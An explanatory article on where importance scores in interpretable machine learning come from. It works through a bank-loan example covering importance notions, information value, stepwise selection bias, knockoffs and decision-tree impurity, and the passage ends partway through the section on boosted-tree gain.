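# Where explanations of a model come from: importance scores from building it and inspection after training

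## What an explanation of a model is and the two places it can come from

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes how the model turns its inputs into its outputs. Banks and hospitals use such models to support decisions about people, and scientists use them to find out which measurements are associated with a disease or a chemical reaction. The field that studies these explanations is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. Many of its methods produce a list of input variables, each with a number for its "importance", but the methods measure very different things.

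A bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each row is one borrower, and each column is a variable, such as income, age or the number of missed payments. Many papers call a variable a "feature". One further column, the outcome, records whether the borrower repaid. The bank wants a formula that turns a new applicant's variables into a score. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as any fixed function $f_\theta(x)$ that produces a prediction from an input $x$ given parameters $\theta$. Training, or fitting, sets the parameters using past data. The bank trains on 8,000 rows and sets aside the other 2,000 as held-out data, to measure the model's errors on borrowers whose records did not influence the parameters.

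Suppose training produces this formula, with income in tens of thousands:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{income} - 0.6 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The bank approves anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed two payments scores $2.0 - 1.2 = 0.8$, so the bank refuses her. A local explanation describes one decision, such as "Her missed payments lowered her score by 1.2 points, and with one fewer she would have scored 1.4." A global explanation describes the model over all applicants, such as "Each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.6 points, as much as 15,000 of income raises it."

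### Building the model or inspecting it afterwards

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, divide interpretability methods into those used while building a model and those used after training it. Model-based methods constrain the model's form so that the result is readable. These constraints can reduce predictive accuracy, so Murdoch and colleagues recommend model-based methods mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. Post-hoc methods extract information about what a trained model has learned, without changing its predictions.

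Building a model can produce a readable model, but it also produces the scores that the fitting software used to choose variables and thresholds. People publish those scores as explanations even when nobody can read the finished model. Construction can therefore produce two different things, a record of why the software chose something and a part that the model uses when it predicts.

Suppose the software considered thirty variables and kept missed payments because a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.001, meaning that an association at least that strong would have a probability of 0.1% if missed payments had nothing to do with repayment. That p-value is a record of fitting. So is impurity importance, the total improvement in a decision tree's splitting criterion from splits on a variable. The weight of −0.6 is a working part of the model, and so is a threshold in a tree, such as "more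 than one missed payment?".

A simple test can tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the model's computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. In the bank's model, halving the weight on missed payments to 0.3 raises the refused applicant's score from 0.8 to 1.4, so she gets her loan. Changing the p-value in the training log from 0.001 to 0.9 changes no applicant's result, because the software used the p-value only to decide whether to keep the column, and the finished formula does not contain it.

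This is why only working parts can explain a single decision exactly. The refused applicant's score is exactly the sum of 2.0 and −1.2. The p-value is 0.001 for every applicant, including those with no missed payments, whose scores the variable did not change. A record explains how the variable got into the model, which an auditor may well want to know, though the refused applicant probably doesn't.

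An explanation can be exact but useless. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a list of its thousands of thresholds would be an exact explanation that helps no one understand it. The same is true of a list of every weight in a large neural network. Murdoch and colleagues describe the main challenge of the model-based route as finding models simple enough for the audience to understand and sophisticated enough to fit the data. Gao and colleagues also count mixed designs as intrinsic, where some information bypasses the readable components through a side channel. The readable components in these models drive the output but account for only part of it.

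### Cases near the border

Permutation importance is the rise in a trained model's error when someone shuffles the values of one variable. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) credits it to Leo Breiman's work in 2001, the year he introduced random forests. Forest software commonly offers it next to impurity importance, which accumulates while the trees grow. Permutation importance instead needs a finished forest to run the shuffled rows through, so Christoph Molnar's online textbook classifies it as a post-hoc method in the chapter *Methods Overview*.

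The method, not the type of model, determines whether an explanation comes from building the model or from inspecting it after training. An earlier edition of the same textbook, under *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, notes that post-hoc methods also work on models that are already readable. For example, the bank could shuffle the missed-payments column in its two-term formula and get a valid post-hoc score. That score would measure how much the formula's accuracy depends on that column, which nobody can read from the weight alone.

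Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) is harder to classify. The analyst deletes a column, trains again, and compares the errors of the two models. This happens after the original training, so it counts as inspection. But the result shows how well the training procedure can do with and without the column, and may reveal little about the particular formula the bank applied to the refused applicant. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a neural network's internal activations, also involves new training, but it is clearly post hoc because the original network stays fixed.

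### Five meanings of "important"

Explanations from either route usually claim that some variable matters. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what would have to hold for the variable *not* to matter. They borrow the idea from classical statistics, where a null hypothesis states what the absence of an effect would look like. A "null importance" is a statement about the whole population that specifies what it means for a variable to be irrelevant. Several such statements are possible, and they are not equivalent. Below, $X_j$ is the variable, $X_{-j}$ is all the other variables, and $Y$ is the outcome.

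- *Marginal.* The variable is null if $I(X_j;Y)=0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a quantity that is zero exactly when two things are statistically independent. Does an applicant's postcode, taken alone, help to predict repayment?
- *Conditional.* The variable is null if $I(X_j;Y\mid X_{-j})=0$. Does the postcode still help once the bank knows income, debts and everything else on file?
- *Risk-based.* The variable is null if $R^*_{-j}-R^*=0$. Here $R^*$ is the lowest expected error that any model of a chosen kind can reach, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without $X_j$. Would the best scorecard the bank could build get worse if the bank stopped collecting postcodes?
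- *Functional.* The variable is null if $f(x)$ stays the same whatever the value of $x_j$, either everywhere (globally) or in the neighbourhood of one input (locally). Would the score move if a clerk typed in another postcode and left the rest alone?
- *Causal.* The variable is null if $P(Y\mid \text{do}(X_j=x))$ is the same for every $x$, where "do" means setting the variable by intervention. Would borrowers repay more often if they moved house?

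The functional notion concerns only the function $f$ and needs no data on who repaid. The other four concern the world, and the risk-based one also depends on which kind of model the bank is willing to use.

A variable can be null in one sense and relevant in another. The four cases in this table adapt constructions by Raskutti and colleagues to lending. In each case, the bank's model predicts as well as its variables allow.

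| Variable | Marginal | Conditional | Risk-based | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment schedule that must match the borrower's pay pattern | null | relevant | relevant | relevant | null on average |
| Second copy of the income column, averaged with the first | relevant | null | null | relevant | null |
| Years of schooling, acting only through income | relevant | null | null | null | relevant |
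| Recent credit enquiries, a symptom of unrecorded job trouble | relevant | relevant | relevant | relevant | null |

In the schedule case, half the borrowers earn monthly and half seasonally. Half the loans fall due monthly and half after the harvest, independently of how the borrower earns. A borrower repays exactly when the two match. The schedule alone doesn't help predict repayment, since 50% of borrowers repay under either one, but the schedule and pay pattern together predict it perfectly. The causal entry is odd because the definition compares whole populations. A bank that moved every loan to monthly payments would still see half of them repaid, even though the move would reverse the outcome for every borrower whose schedule changed. Raskutti and colleagues list a case of this type as causally relevant in their simulations, which fits the effect on individuals but conflicts with their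 own definition.

In the duplicate case, the bank holds income from the application form and income from the tax office, the two agree in every row, and the model computes $\tfrac12 x_1+\tfrac12 x_2$. Either column could be dropped without loss, but the function depends on both. For example, $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=1$. No borrower in the data has the values $(2,0)$, but functional dependence doesn't require that an input occur in the data. Editing the number on the form won't make anyone repay, so its causal effect on repayment is zero.

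Schooling raises income, and higher income makes repayment more likely, but the model uses only income. More schooling would therefore help borrowers repay, even though a bank that already knows their incomes would not predict repayment any better by also knowing their schooling. Credit enquiries, by contrast, predict default without causing it. People who fear losing their jobs apply for credit in many places and later default, so deleting the enquiries from their files would not prevent the defaults.

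The conditional and risk-based notions agree in all four rows, but they can also disagree. Suppose the amount a borrower repays depends on the square of the distance between his age and 45, and ages are spread evenly around 45. A column holding that square adds no information once the age is known. But if the bank uses only weighted sums of its columns, it needs the squared column to fit the curve, and its error rises when that column is removed.

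Raskutti and colleagues also prove conditions under which these notions agree. Marginal and causal relevance agree if someone assigns the variable at random. Functional and conditional relevance agree if the outcome contains no noise, no variable is redundant, and some regularity conditions hold. Conditional and risk-based relevance agree if the class of models is rich enough and the error measure rewards getting the full probability distribution right. A bank cannot assign incomes at random, repayment involves luck, and financial variables overlap heavily, so in lending only conditional and risk-based relevance could plausibly agree.

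Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest on 731 days of bike-rental records with 12 variables. The forest predicted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 on test data. They then computed permutation importance and LOCO. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of the records among the top six variables, but ranked them differently. The two rankings may both be correct. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can give insight into more than one type of association at once, so an analyst has to choose the question before choosing the score. For some scores, it isn't clear what is being measured. In their overview of methods, Raskutti and colleagues list the target of impurity importance as "unclear".

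### Stable, faithful, true

Singh (2022), in *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning*, defines what interpretability produces as knowledge about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". These relationships can differ, so an explanation of a lending model can be right about the model and wrong about borrowers. Asking whether an explanation is "reliable" therefore combines at least three questions: whether the score is stable, whether it is faithful to the model, and whether it is true of the world.

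A score is stable if it stays roughly the same when the bank retrains the model on another sample of customers or with another random seed. Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a prerequisite, holding that nobody should interpret parts of a model that change under small, reasonable changes to the data. Stability is the easiest property to check but proves the least on its own, since even a method that ranked variables alphabetically would be perfectly stable. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) adopts the distinction between trueness and precision from the measurement standard ISO 5725 and requires an interpretation to have both, with stability corresponding to precision.

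Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not the model's predictions are right. Murdoch and colleagues call it descriptive accuracy and contrast it with predictive accuracy, the model's fit to the data. A complete reading of a model's working parts is automatically faithful. A record of fitting can describe training accurately and still mislead about the model, for instance if a variable passed its test easily but then received a tiny weight. The faithfulness of post-hoc explanations has to be shown case by case. Gao and colleagues point out that many attribution methods rely on simplified local approximations of the model, and that probes find correlations without establishing that the network uses them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which argues for building interpretable models instead, acknowledges that post-hoc methods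 can succeed but says that standard training does not guarantee it. It also raises what it calls the Rashomon problem, that several models can predict about equally well but call for different explanations, so even a faithful explanation of one of them can be arbitrary.

A stable score that is faithful to the model can still be wrong about the world. Ewald and colleagues give an example. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be identical, let $Y$ be independent of both, and let the model be $f(x)=x_1-x_2$. On real rows the two features cancel, so the model always predicts zero and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to 3, which gives a permutation importance of 2. The score correctly reflects that $f$ depends on $x_1$, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that $X_1$ carries information about $Y$.

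Better models help make importance scores more accurate. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) derives, for LOCO and for a global score based on Shapley values, that the error in the importance estimate depends on how far the underlying models fall short of the best achievable ones. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not reveal causes or mechanisms. An analyst computes a model's reliability from its agreement with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness from the model alone. Neither calculation uses information about how the phenomenon works, so that information has to come from independent theory or from experiments on the phenomenon itself.

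The credit-enquiries case supports Oh and Jin's conclusion. Even if a model predicted perfectly and its explanation were flawless, enquiries could rank near the top of the list, and a bank that then discouraged enquiries would not save any loans. But their conclusion covers causal and mechanistic claims, and claims about association are easier to support. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero permutation importance implies marginal relevance, provided the variable is independent of the other variables once the outcome is known. Whether a score is true of the world therefore depends on which notion of relevance is meant.

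## Scores used to choose which variables enter a model

A bank that has thirty variables on each borrower rarely wants them all in its model. Some cost money to collect, some nearly repeat one another, and some have nothing to do with repayment. Analysts therefore score the variables and keep the best ones. The scores often end up in the model's documentation as a list of which variables matter.

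### Filter scores and information value

A filter score ranks variables before anyone fits a model. The best-known one is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. Mutual information measures dependence of any shape:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Each term compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. In the earlier case, the amount repaid depends on the squared distance between a borrower's age and 45. Its correlation with age is zero because the rise on one side of 45 cancels the fall on the other, but its mutual information with age is large.

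Credit scoring has its own filter score, the information value. The analyst groups a variable's values into bins and compares the good borrowers, who repaid, with the bad ones, who did not. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) writes $P_g(j)$ and $P_b(j)$ for the shares of all good and all bad borrowers that fall in bin $j$. The weight of evidence of a bin, a term that *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) traces to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, is the logarithm of their ratio. The information value adds up the weights, each multiplied by the gap between the two shares:

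$$\text{WoE}_j=\ln\frac{P_g(j)}{P_b(j)},\qquad \text{IV}=\sum_j\big(P_g(j)-P_b(j)\big)\,\text{WoE}_j$$

Suppose one bin contains borrowers with two or more missed payments, and it holds 20% of the good borrowers and 50% of the bad ones. The other bin holds the remaining 80% of the good borrowers and 50% of the bad ones.

$$(0.2-0.5)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=(-0.3)(-0.916)=0.275$$

$$(0.8-0.5)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}=(0.3)(0.470)=0.141$$

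The information value is $0.275+0.141=0.416$. Some authors put the bad borrowers on top of the ratio, which flips the sign of every weight but leaves the information value unchanged.

The bank can also use a weight of evidence to update its odds. If 10% of all borrowers default, the odds of repayment are 9 to 1. For someone with two missed payments, the bank multiplies by $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and gets 3.6 to 1, a 22% chance of default. For everyone else it multiplies by 1.6 and gets 14.4 to 1, or about 6%.

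Different filter scores can react differently to the same change in the data. In the table below, the two bins stay as they are and only the share of bad borrowers changes. Correlation here is between two yes/no columns, one for missed payments and one for default.

| Share of bad borrowers | Correlation | Mutual information | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.416 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.051 | 0.416 |

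Mutual information measures how much a column reduces uncertainty about the outcome, and there is more uncertainty to reduce when half the loans go bad. The information value compares good borrowers with bad ones, regardless of how many there are of each.

In a common table, a variable is rated useless below 0.02, weak up to 0.1, medium up to 0.3, strong up to 0.5 and suspicious above that, so 0.416 counts as strong. A very high value often means that a column contains something the bank recorded after the default. Rojas, Alvarez and Rojas (2023), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Information Value (IV)*, searched for the origin of these thresholds and found no mathematical or theoretical argument for them. They suspect the numbers came from accumulated experience, but grant that the popular rule of keeping variables at 0.1 or above works reasonably well under suitable conditions.

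It works badly when one class is small. If a variable has nothing to do with repayment, the two sets of shares still differ by chance, and a short calculation gives the average information value that results:

$$E[\text{IV}]\approx(r-1)\left(\frac1{n_g}+\frac1{n_b}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of bins, and $n_g$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers. With ten bins, 100 bad borrowers and a very large number of good ones, a column of random numbers has an average score of 0.09 and passes the 0.1 threshold in about a third of samples. Rojas and colleagues found a false-positive rate of almost 40% in simulations with heavy imbalance. They propose replacing the thresholds with a significance test that relies on a normal approximation. But their variance formula gives zero when good and bad borrowers have identical distributions, which is the case the test has to rule out. The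 ordinary chi-squared test on the same table of counts does not have this problem.

### Interactions and duplicates

All of these scores take one variable at a time, so they measure marginal relevance and can miss variables that are informative only together. The standard example is the exclusive-or of two yes/no variables, which is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The earlier loans with monthly or harvest-time repayments follow this pattern, since a borrower defaults when either the pay or the repayments are monthly, but not both. Half of the good borrowers and half of the bad ones have monthly due dates, so the weight of evidence is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$ in both bins, and correlation, mutual information and information value are all zero. The same holds for whether the borrower is paid monthly, even though the two variables together determine the outcome.

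Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, define a version of the score that can detect such pairs. Their conditional weight of evidence is the change in an applicant's log odds of default when the bank learns one variable after it already knows all the others:

$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

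The conditional information value is the average of $W_j$ among bad borrowers minus its average among good ones. To keep the numbers finite, suppose that mismatched borrowers default 90% of the time and matched ones 10%. The chance of default given only how a borrower earns is 50%, a log odds of 0. Learning the due date changes the log odds to $+2.197$ for mismatched borrowers and $-2.197$ for matched ones. Nine in ten bad borrowers are mismatched, so their average $W_j$ is $0.9(2.197)-0.1(2.197)=1.758$. The average for good borrowers is $-1.758$, and the difference is 3.52.

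| | Each alone | Each, given the other | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Two copies of one column | 0.416 | 0 | 0.416 |

Copies produce the opposite error. If the bank has income from the application form, the tax office and the employer, all three columns get nearly the same score, and a list of the "top three variables" may contain income three times. Adding up the scores counts the same information three times. Conditional scores don't sum to the joint value either, since two copies get zero each and the scores of the exclusive-or pair sum to twice its joint value. Sudjianto and Burakov make the scores sum correctly by averaging over the orders in which the bank could learn the variables, which gives 1.76 to each member of the exclusive-or pair and 0.208 to each copy. But this requires first modeling the outcome from all the variables together,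 which removes a filter's advantage of needing no model. In their simulation, weak effects were also hard to distinguish from estimation error.

A cheaper fix subtracts a penalty for overlap. Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR) builds a list $S$ one variable at a time, each time adding the variable with the highest value of

$$I(X_j;Y)-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}I(X_j;X_s)$$

When income is the only variable on the list, an exact copy of it can't score above zero, because the copy shares at least as much information with income as with the outcome. The penalty doesn't help identify the exclusive-or pair, because both variables have zero relevance and zero overlap and so score the same as noise.

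### Stepwise selection

Stepwise selection scores variables while the software fits a regression. In the forward version, the software starts with no variables, tries each one, and adds the one with the smallest p-value. It then tries each remaining variable alongside those already in the model, and stops when no candidate has a p-value below a set limit. The backward version starts with all the variables and drops the one with the largest p-value. Many programs combine the two and recheck earlier choices after each addition.

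Each p-value depends on the variables already in the model, so a second copy of income is not added. If two income columns are nearly identical, small chance differences in the sample determine which one enters. An auditor who sees in the log that tax-office income was not selected might conclude that it is unrelated to repayment, when it would have entered if the other column had been missing. This method also misses the exclusive-or pair, because neither column improves a weighted sum, with or without the other. The analyst has to think of adding their product as an extra column.

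### Why a surviving score overstates importance

A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence of a real effect when software tested fifty variables and reported those with the lowest p-values than when the analyst chose the variable in advance. With fifty independent noise variables, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed what can happen when the same data are used to choose variables and then to test them. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers and treated one column as the outcome. He regressed it on the other fifty, kept the variables with p-values below 0.25, and ran a second regression with only those variables on the same 100 rows. Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej repeated it 1,000 times in a 2017 blog post, *Freedman's paradox*. The p-value for the test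 of whether the variables jointly explain anything averaged 0.50 in the first regression, as it should for noise, and 0.011 in the second. The average F statistic, which should be about 1 for noise, rose from 1.05 to 3.28.

The fit got worse, with $R^2$ falling from 0.50 to 0.31. It looked more impressive because the model now used only about a dozen variables, and the second test did not account for the nearly forty that the screening had removed.

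Stepwise selection also exaggerates real effects. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated samples of 40 rows in which one variable had a true weight of 0.05 and seven others had none. When stepwise selection put the weak variable in the model, its estimated weight averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. With 40 rows, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so it must be at least about 0.23 in size to meet the p-value limit of 0.15 for entry, and no estimate near 0.05 can pass. The average is below 0.23 only because some estimates enter with the wrong sign.

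They also tested confidence intervals on pure noise, with 40 rows and 20 variables. For variables that were selected, the 95% intervals contained the true weight of zero only 41.9% of the time. With an entry limit of 0.05, the figure is 0%, because a variable enters exactly when its 95% interval excludes zero. Lukacs and colleagues got close to 95% by averaging over all 1,048,576 possible regressions, counting a variable's weight as zero wherever it was absent. Their variables were independent, however. When variables overlap, a weight has a different meaning in each regression, so it is less clear what the average measures.

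These examples have extremely few rows per variable. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992; a different Freedman) found in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* that the error rates of forward selection differ from their stated level enough to matter in practice once there is more than one variable for every four observations. A bank with thirty variables and 8,000 rows is far below that ratio. Forward selection will still occasionally let in a noise variable, but with a tiny weight.

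Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two cancer datasets, one of 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each and one of 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes were enough for almost perfect diagnosis. Those researchers had measured the error by cross-validation, which leaves out some samples, trains on the rest, tests on those left out, and repeats until every sample has been left out once. But they had chosen the genes beforehand using all the samples, so the left-out samples had already influenced the choice.

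Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again from scratch each time they left samples out. With a classical linear classifier and forward selection on the colon data, the estimated error was 6.5% for three genes without this correction, and about 15% for rules with more than seven genes with it. On the leukaemia data, the correction raised the estimated error from zero to about 5%. They also split the colon samples in half fifty times, choosing genes and training a support vector machine on one half and testing it on the other. The average test error was at least 17.5% for any number of genes.

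In their most telling test, they shuffled the labels so that no gene had anything to do with the diagnosis. Over 20 shuffled datasets, the old method still estimated an error near zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, as expected for genes unrelated to the diagnosis.

Correcting the error estimate does not make the list of genes trustworthy. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that repeating the selection on slightly different samples will generally produce a list that shares at most a few genes with the original. Another set of patients would probably have changed which three genes were chosen, so a doctor cannot safely assume they are "the genes that matter."

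### Remedies for selection bias

Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The analyst chooses variables on one half of the rows and computes p-values on the other half. These p-values have their stated error rates however the variables were chosen, provided the rows are independent draws from the same population and the test itself is valid. In Freedman's design, about 12.5 of the 50 noise variables would be selected on the first half, and on average 0.6 noise variables would then pass a 5% test on the second half. Each task gets only half the data, but the bank has enough rows for this. Ambroise and McLachlan considered setting samples aside impractical for datasets as small as theirs.

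Selective inference uses all the rows and corrects the p-value for the selection. Suppose the software reports a variable only if its z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error, is beyond ±1.96, and one variable has a score of 2.2. The usual p-value is 0.028. But only 5% of noise variables get reported at all, so the relevant question is how many of *those* reach 2.2:

$$\frac{P(|Z|>2.2)}{P(|Z|>1.96)}=\frac{0.028}{0.05}=0.56$$

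More than half do, so the result is not evidence of anything. The same idea works for forward stepwise regression and for the lasso, a fitting method that sets many weights to exactly zero, because in both cases the analyst can write "the software chose these variables" as a set of linear inequalities on the outcomes. The corrected p-values have the right error rate among the chosen variables. The standard calculation assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance, and a selection rule that the analyst can write down in full. An analyst who also looked at a few plots and dropped a column has violated the last assumption. Variables that barely passed selection tend to get extremely wide confidence intervals.

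Stability selection deals with the changing lists. The analyst draws, say, 100 random halves of the data, runs the selection on each, and keeps the variables chosen in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, who proposed the method in 2010, proved a bound on the expected number $V$ of noise variables that get through:

$$E[V]\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

Here $p$ is the number of variables, $q$ is the average number chosen per run, and $\pi$ must be above one half. With 2,000 genes, 20 chosen per run and $\pi=0.9$, the bound is $400/(0.8\times2000)=0.25$, or at most one false gene in every four such studies on average. The proof assumes that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing and that all noise variables have the same chance of selection. The second assumption is doubtful for genes, because a noise gene correlated with a real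 one gets chosen more often. Duplicate variables can also cause the analyst to miss useful ones. If each run chooses only one of two duplicate income columns, each column appears in about half the runs, and the analyst discards both.

Knockoffs control the share of false entries in the final list. For each variable, the analyst generates a fake one, the knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The fakes must be such that swapping any variable with its own knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst then scores the real and fake columns together, for example by the size of their lasso weights, and subtracts each knockoff's score from the real variable's score to get $W_j$. A variable that adds nothing to the others is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive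 ones are false. To keep the expected share of false entries at or below 10%, the analyst finds the smallest cut-off $t$ with

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1$$

and keeps every variable with $W_j\ge t$. If 40 variables reach the cut-off and 3 fall below its negative, the ratio is $4/40$, which just passes. The 1 in the numerator means that at a 10% target the list has at least ten variables or none, so knockoffs suit a genome better than a scorecard.

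Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2015 for linear models with normal noise and at least as many rows as variables. A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows any relationship between the variables and the outcome, but it requires the joint distribution of the variables, which the analyst usually has to estimate. A "false" selection here is a variable that is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other variables are known. If two income columns are identical, each column's knockoff must also be identical to it, so $W_j=0$ and neither column is selected. None of these four remedies helps select the exclusive-or pair if the underlying score is zero for both variables.

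### How researchers evaluate filter methods

New filter methods keep appearing, and the papers proposing them nearly always report that they outperform existing methods. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, examined 28 studies from 1994 to 2025, most of them on mRMR and its relatives. The win rate, meaning the percentage of a study's datasets on which the new method beat every competitor, averaged 78% across the studies. It fell from 100% in studies before 2010 to 75.7% in the 2010s and 68.5% in the 2020s. Over the same period, the average number of datasets per study rose from 3.4 to 11, and the average number of competitors rose from 2.6 to 7.7.

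Ebiele and colleagues suspect that researchers choose datasets and competitors that favour their own method. In one study they examined closely, leaving out one difficult cancer dataset would have raised the new method's average accuracy from 83.95% to 87.61%. Choosing favourable tests makes a method look better than it is, which is Freedman's problem applied to tests instead of variables. The evidence for deliberate or unconscious bias is indirect, though. More competitors make it harder to beat all of them even in a fair test, and a maturing field leaves less room for improvement, as Ebiele and colleagues acknowledge.

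Their statistics also need some care. They picked the 28 studies by hand, and where a study reported several set-ups, they recorded the one in which the new method did best. Their regression of win rate on the numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods has an $R^2$ of 0.33, but with about 25 usable studies, three variables of pure noise would give an average $R^2$ of around 0.12. Only six of the 28 studies compared the new filter with a model that uses every variable, and in those six the filter won on 73.6% of datasets on average. This is evidence against their conclusion that most new filters cannot beat such a model.

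The missing comparison still supports their main recommendation, which is to test every new filter against using all the variables and against simply keeping the $k$ highest-scoring ones. Simple scores can do well, and several of the top entrants in a 2003 feature-selection competition used plain correlation filters. But all these comparisons measure prediction accuracy, which is a weak test of a ranking that people will read as an explanation. A filter that replaced form income with tax-office income would predict just as well but give the reader a different list.

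## Scores used to choose thresholds in decision trees

A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes/no questions, such as "Is income above 29,500?", and gives everyone in the same final group the same prediction. While building the tree, the fitting software chooses the variable and threshold for each question by scoring every candidate pair. Adding up a variable's scores from the chosen questions across a forest of trees gives its impurity importance.

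### How the software picks a split

Suppose the bank trains a tree on ten applicants, five of whom defaulted. Here they are in order of income, in thousands:

| Income | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 47 | 55 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. If $p_k$ is the share of the group in class $k$, then

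$$G=1-\sum_k p_k^2,\qquad\text{which for two classes is } 2p(1-p).$$

The Gini impurity of a group is the probability that two random draws from it (with replacement) have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 when there are two equally common outcomes, as there are among the ten applicants.

Ten different incomes allow nine thresholds, each halfway between two neighbours. For each threshold, the software computes the impurity of the two resulting groups and averages them, weighted by size. A threshold of 29.5 puts four defaulters on one side, with impurity 0. The other side has one defaulter and five people who repaid:

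$$\frac{4}{10}\times 0+\frac{6}{10}\times 2\times\frac16\times\frac56=0.167$$

Impurity therefore falls by 0.333, from 0.5 to 0.167. The next-best income thresholds, 25.5 and 44, only reduce it to 0.286. The software then tries the other columns. A yes/no column for missed payments has only one possible threshold. If four of the five defaulters and one of the five others have missed a payment, that split leaves an impurity of 0.32, so the software chooses the income split.

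The software then repeats the search within each group. The four low earners all defaulted, so it doesn't split that group further. Among the other six, the remaining defaulter earns 41,000. Some of the people who repaid earn less than she does and others earn more, so no single income threshold can isolate her. But suppose the bank also stores a randomly assigned file number, and hers is the highest of the six. A threshold on the file number then separates her from the other five, so the software uses it.

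When the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount repaid, trees use the variance instead of Gini impurity. For a yes/no outcome coded as 0 and 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is half the Gini impurity, so both criteria choose the same splits.

### Mean decrease in impurity

A random forest grows hundreds of such trees, each on a random sample of the rows and with a random subset of the variables available at each split. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI), also known as Gini importance, adds up the falls in impurity from every split on a variable and averages the totals over the $T$ trees:

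$$\text{MDI}(X_j)=\frac1T\sum_{\text{trees}}\ \sum_{\substack{\text{nodes } t\text{ that}\\ \text{split on }X_j}}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta G(t)$$

A node $t$ is a group of $n_t$ of the tree's $n$ training rows at some stage of the sorting, and $\Delta G(t)$ is the fall in impurity when the software splits it. In the bank's tree, income gets a score of 0.333. Splitting on the file number reduces the impurity of a six-person node from 0.278 to 0, so the file number gets $0.6\times0.278=0.167$. Software usually rescales the scores to sum to 1, which gives income two thirds of the importance and the file number one third, even though the file number is random.

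The two unscaled scores add up to 0.5, the impurity at the start. Unscaled scores always add up to the starting impurity when a tree grows until every final group is pure, because the splits have then removed all of it. Every reduction in impurity counts toward some variable's score, including reductions due to chance.

### Gain and split count in boosted trees

Boosted trees, such as those built by the program XGBoost, grow one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Their usual importance score is gain, the improvement in the training loss from a split. For a split into a left and a right group, XGBoost computes, up to a constant factor and an optional fixed charge per split,

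$$\text{gain}=\frac{S_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{S_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{(S_L+S_R)^2}{H_L+H_R+\lambda}$$

Here $S$ and $H$ are the sums, over a group's rows, of the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that discourages extreme predictions. Suppose the model starts by giving all ten applicants a 50% chance of default. With the usual loss for yes/no outcomes, each defaulter has a first derivative of −0.5, each non-defaulter has +0.5, and all ten have a second derivative of 0.25. With $\lambda=1$, splitting on income at 29.5 gives $4/2+4/2.5-0=3.6$.

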